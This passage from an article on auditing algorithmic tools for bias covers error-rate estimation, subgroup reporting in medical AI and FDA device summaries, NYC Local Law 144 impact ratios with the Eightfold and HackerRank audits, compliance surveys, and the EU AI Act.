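The researchers had set a margin of 5 points, and all four intervals lie within it. The interval for race no longer fit within the margin once they controlled for the medical guideline in each case, and they rightly call that result inconclusive. The margin is generous, since it allows one group an error rate of 6% and another 11%. The results for sex and age would fit within a much narrower margin.

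The labels are the main weakness. The audit counts a recommendation as wrong only if a nurse disagreed with it, so if nurses and the tool both send too many women's cases for further review, the audit records no error. It also combines wrong approvals, which cost the insurer money, with unnecessary reviews, which delay a patient's treatment. Only 13% of the files gave the patient's race. The authors work for the company that makes the tool.

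An independent auditor can have even less to work with. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings at Barcelona's public employment agency, where analysts use a commercial platform to search for candidates and write shortlists. In vacancies with mid-range salaries, women's selection rate was 79% of men's. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force.

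The audit could not report a false positive or false negative rate for any group. The agency doesn't record whom the platform filtered out or systematically track who gets hired, and the data don't include candidates' qualifications, so nobody can determine which candidates deserved to be shortlisted. The selection rates also can't be separated into the platform's choices and the analysts', because the vendor keeps its ranking method secret. The audit gives good reason to investigate the agency's process, but it can't show whether another platform would treat women better.

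### Random checks, bounds and several labels

Checking a random sample of unflagged cases is the most direct remedy for missing outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 of a group's 1,000 applications, 60 of them correctly. Investigators check 100 of the other 900 at random and find three with serious errors. That suggests about 27 missed cases among the 900, and an FNR of 27 in 87, or 31%. But the Wilson interval for three in 100 is 1.0% to 8.5%, so the FNR could be from 13% to 56%. When serious errors are rare, a useful estimate for each group requires many more checks.

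These checks also put people under investigation without any grounds for suspicion, which is hard to defend if it means home visits or late payments. Amsterdam's re-investigations before the pilot avoided most of this harm because they had no consequences. *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, openresearch.amsterdam's analysis of another model, concluded that the city needed cases from sources other than citizens' reports to reduce bias in its investigations. Courts have less freedom, since few people would accept releasing dangerous defendants at random to improve the data.

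When checks are impossible, the auditor can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest error rates that fit the records. In the bail example, nobody knows what the 200 jailed people in group Y would have done. If all of them would have reoffended, the FPR is 120 in 480, or 25%. If none would have, it is 320 in 680, or 47%. The true rate, 40%, is within this range, but so is group X's 40%, so the auditor can't tell which group has the higher rate. The auditor could narrow the range by assuming that the jailed people were at least as risky as the flagged people the court released. But if the court jailed people for bad reasons, that assumption would be false and the narrower range could miss the true rate.

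Bounds also help when people's race has to be guessed. According to Xin and colleagues, Nathan Kallus and colleagues showed in 2022 that guessed race generally isn't enough to determine the exact gap between racial groups, and worked out the range of gaps that fit the data. Another method gives a single estimate, but it assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics.

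The auditor can also report results for several labels side by side. A hospital could test a score against costs, the number of chronic conditions and emergency visits. ProPublica also tested COMPAS's score for violent crime against arrests for violent offenses, and found an FPR of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. This 20-point gap is close to the 21-point gap for the general score, so arrests for minor offenses alone don't explain the general score's gap. If two classifiers rank the same way on every label, the choice of label matters less. But both of ProPublica's labels depend on an arrest, so if the police arrest one group more readily for both violent and minor offenses, both results will be wrong in the same direction.

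## What developers report and what the rules require

Most buyers, patients and job applicants never see the internal institutional records that the auditors in the previous section used, so they have to rely on what developers publish. To compare two products from published documents, a reader needs each group's error rates at a stated threshold, the number of people each rate is based on, and enough detail to tell whether both products were tested on similar cases.

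### Model cards and medical studies

Mitchell and colleagues included two sample model cards in their proposal, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments, to show developers how to break results down by group. Model cards are now common, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% included evaluation metrics, and about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. A general warning that the model may be biased would presumably count toward that 60%, so the share that report error rates by group is probably much lower.

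Better counts are available for medicine. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies, collected in November 2024, that tested 252 radiology products on the market.

| Attribute | Studies with the number of patients in each group | Studies with results for each group | Studies with both |
|---|---|---|---|
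| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 83 | 77 |

Only 14% of the studies gave both, although 92 of the 545 covered organs such as the breast or prostate, for which a comparison by sex makes little sense. Walston and colleagues found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to give results by group, or that funding from the manufacturer made a difference to whether they did.

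A reader can learn very little about one group from an overall result. The chest X-ray product Lunit Insight CXR had an average sensitivity of 84%, so it missed 16 of every 100 ill patients. If 47 of those 100 were women, it could have missed between 0 and 16 of them, a false negative rate of up to 34%. If 14 of the 100 were Asian, the share in a typical dataset with known ethnicity, it could have missed all of them. These extremes are unlikely, but the overall figure doesn't rule them out.

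Readers also need the number of ill patients in each group. Walston and colleagues estimate that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 people with the disease. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they checked may have been too small to compare men and women.

### Summaries of approved devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of each medical device it clears. Three surveys looked for demographic information in the summaries of devices that use AI: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

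| Survey | Devices | What the summaries contained |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 cleared from 1995 to 2023 | Demographics of the people tested: 4.5%. Some assessment of bias: 8.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 listed by August 2024, 505 of them with a clinical study | Of the 505, information on sex subgroups: 28.7%. On age subgroups: 23.2% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 168 authorized in 2024 | Sex of the people tested: 43.5%. Race or ethnicity: 15.5% |

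The shares differ partly because the surveys counted different things. A summary can give the number of women tested without their error rate, so the share of summaries with error rates by group may be well below these figures. Even overall sensitivity was reported for only 36% of the 505 devices with a clinical study.

The studies are also small. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, the median sample size was 300 people among the devices whose summaries reported one. If half of those people were women and a fifth of the women were ill, the FNR for women would be based on only 30 people.

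*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of 20 products approved in Japan. Three had results by scanner brand. One lung nodule detector, for example, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

All these surveys cover only public information. Walston and colleagues note that regulators don't require companies to publish the evidence behind an approval, so a company may have tested its product on each group and given the results only to the regulator. A missing number doesn't prove that nobody did the test, but it prevents a hospital from using the public documents to compare two products.

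### How New York City's impact ratio works

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The details are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which includes a worked example. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor does the following:

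1. Calculate each group's selection rate. In the city's example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%).
2. Find the group with the highest rate, which here is white applicants.
3. Divide every group's rate by the highest rate. The result is the group's impact ratio. For Black applicants, it is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84.
4. Do this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined.

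US agencies that enforce employment law generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination worth investigating. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

The impact ratio doesn't measure errors, because an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants were qualified. Classifier B from the first section called half of each group positive, so its impact ratio would be a perfect 1, even though its error rates were 5% in group X and 30% in group Y. A tool with equal error rates can also have a low ratio. Suppose its FPR and FNR are 10% in both groups, but 50% of the first group and 30% of the second are qualified. It will select 50% of the first group and 34% of the second, a ratio of 0.68.

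Many tools give scores and leave the employer to choose a threshold. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This makes the calculation possible without a threshold, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of 1,000 each have 500 people above the median, so the ratio of their scoring rates is 1. If the employer interviews the top 200, and 150 come from the first group and 50 from the second, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.33.

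The rule doesn't require confidence intervals. In the city's own example of a scoring tool, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 compared with Hispanic men. The scoring rate is 25% for the women (3 of 12), with a confidence interval of 9% to 53%, and 75% for the men (12 of 16), with an interval of 51% to 90%.

### Small categories and pooled employers

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the category's size and rate and the reason for the omission. The city added this option after public comments on an earlier draft. A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small, because precision depends on the number of people in the group. Under this rule, an auditor may omit the ratio for a group of 290,000 in a dataset of 15 million but must report it for a group of five among 200 applicants.

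The city also lets vendors pool data from several employers, and in its example the auditor merges all the data into one table. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that this obscures differences between positions and even between employers. The accompanying table uses invented figures for a tool shared by two employers to show how much pooling can hide.

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
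|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 of 200 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Second | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 220 of 500 (44%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.95 |

Both employers select women at a lower rate than men, and both ratios are below 0.8. The pooled ratio looks acceptable because more women applied to the employer that selects a larger share of its applicants.

### An audit from 2026

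Eightfold sells software that rates how well a candidate fits a job, from zero to five stars. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) covers assessments from 2024 and 2025. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and the auditing firm BABL AI reviewed them and passed the product in March 2026. The table shows some of the results.

| Group | Records, in millions | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
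|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.4 | 62.8% | 1.000 |
| Men | 13.4 | 60.5% | 0.962 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 2.1 | 67.2% | 1.000 |
| Black | 2.2 | 64.8% | 0.965 |
| White | 5.3 | 64.8% | 0.964 |
| Asian | 4.9 | 63.0% | 0.938 |
| Hispanic women | 1.2 | 70.5% | 1.000 |
| White men | 2.3 | 62.2% | 0.882 |
| Asian women | 1.6 | 62.1% | 0.880 |

This is more than many vendors publish. It includes the size and rate of every group, even two Indigenous groups below the 2% limit. The smaller group has 46,422 records, plenty for a precise rate.

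The missing records are a bigger problem. Another 75.0 million had no known gender and 85.6 million had no known race, so the gender results cover about 24% of the records and the race results about 15%. If the records with no known gender were split evenly between women and men, and 40% of those women and 60% of those men reached the median, the ratio for all women would be about 0.75. There is no particular reason to expect this, but the published figures don't rule it out.

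Eightfold also counts scores "at or above" the median, while under the city's rule, only scores above it count. Because ratings come in half-star steps, many candidates can tie at the median, and including them can raise the ratio. If 40% of one group and 30% of another score above the median, the ratio is 0.75. If a further 20% of each group score at the median, Eightfold's method raises the rates to 60% and 50%, and the ratio to 0.83.

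Eightfold wrongly states that women scored at higher rates than men in every racial and ethnic group. Its own table gives 62.1% for Asian women and 64.1% for Asian men.

An employer couldn't use these results to choose between Eightfold and a rival. The two vendors' ratios would come from different applicants and jobs, and neither vendor would have to report how many qualified people its tool rejected.

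### Who complies with the New York law

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule a human's conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, and of 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Others may have sent the notice by email or put the audit where the students couldn't find it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which is the "null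 compliance" of the title.

The published audits may also be the favorable ones. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the survey were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), thought many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. *Auditing Work* drew on 16 interviews and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits.

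Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier survey, because one audit can contain 20 or more ratios and is counted if any of them is low. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance in small groups. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone, where the groups are usually largest.

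Gerchick and colleagues also found that in 16% of the audit reports, the auditors had used test data instead of data from real applicants. Some had generated the scores with a random number function, which provides no information about the tool. Some employers appeared to have posted identical results, probably because the rules allow them to pool their data.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 70% of the ratios fell below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the rest, 28% of the ratios did.

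According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it ineffective. City staff had found one problem when they checked the posted audits of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

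The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Stricter enforcement might produce more audits, but those audits would still omit error rates unless the city changed its rules.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to requiring error rates by group. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and many kinds of police work. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The technical documentation must also give its accuracy for those groups.

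The Act doesn't specify which groups or error rates to report, and it doesn't require confidence intervals. One vendor could report accuracy for men and women while another reported the false negative rate by age, and a buyer couldn't compare the two. Buyers get the instructions, while the technical documentation is for the authorities. For many uses, though not policing or migration, the vendor must also put the instructions in a public database.

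EU data protection law normally restricts the use of data on race, religion or health, which makes it hard to test for bias. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. Sex and age aren't among the restricted categories, so a vendor with no results for women or older people can't cite this restriction as the reason.

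These provisions were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Ragnedda and Ruiu report that a political agreement has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems while standards and guidance are completed. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed that these requirements apply no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

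### Standards for biometrics and health research

ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024, sets requirements for measuring and reporting how the error rates of face recognition and other biometric systems vary between demographic groups. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. If two vendors follow it, a buyer should find their results in similar terms, but the vendors may have used different photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec and Idemia on the same people, which made it possible to compare them. A police force would therefore learn more by having one laboratory test every bidder.

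TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what medical researchers should include in papers on clinical prediction models. It recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. None of the other rules or checklists discussed here recommends group results with intervals as clearly.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, has 40 items for studies of diagnostic accuracy, including some on bias and fairness. An earlier version of STARD had an item for reporting the table of test results against patients' true condition. If authors published that table for every group, readers could calculate all the error rates and their confidence intervals.

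Two papers that follow these checklists perfectly may still have tested their products at different hospitals, on patients who were harder or easier to diagnose. Walston and colleagues collected their studies only months after TRIPOD+AI appeared and before STARD-AI did, so their survey can't show whether the checklists have improved reporting.

### Objections to publishing more

One objection is that results for very small groups can reveal private information. In HackerRank's (2024) audit of software that flags suspected plagiarism in coding tests, one category contains a single Native American woman. Its selection rate is 1.000, meaning the software didn't flag her, so anyone who knew she was in the data could learn her result. There were two Native American men, one of whom the software flagged, so each could work out the other's result. HackerRank had guessed everyone's race and sex from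 their names, which makes identification less certain but adds errors of its own. New York's rule contributes to the problem because it requires audits to report the size and rate of even the smallest categories.

Hiding the smallest cell isn't always enough to protect privacy. If a summary lists three Native American applicants and two Native American men, a reader can subtract to find the one woman. The publisher then has to hide a second cell or combine several years of data, but can still give a regulator the complete table. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the rate for a group of one person, but not for Eightfold's group of 46,422.

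Employers also worry about lawsuits. *Null Compliance* points out that an employer who posts a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the maximum fine for not posting is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine. Lawmakers could give employers some protection from liability for what they disclose, but if the protection were too broad, applicants would lose the evidence the audit was supposed to provide. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcement agency, which would post them all in one place so that employers could no longer quietly replace or remove old ones.

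Publishing also exposes mistakes that an auditor missed. HackerRank's table lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women but only 1,070 Black applicants, so at least one row must be wrong. The auditor, BABL AI, nevertheless passed HackerRank. Its criteria included evidence that HackerRank had calculated the uncertainty of the ratios, but the published table has no intervals. If the company did calculate them, adding them to the table would have taken almost no work.

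The hardest objection to answer is that developers often don't know people's race. Asking applicants leaves large gaps, as Eightfold's figures show, and guessing from names can distort the comparison in either direction. A developer can instead recruit volunteers who state their own race, sex and age, and test the product on them. This works well for face recognition, where the developer knows the right answer at once. It is much slower for a tool that predicts who will do well in a job, because somebody has to hire the volunteers and wait to see how they perform.
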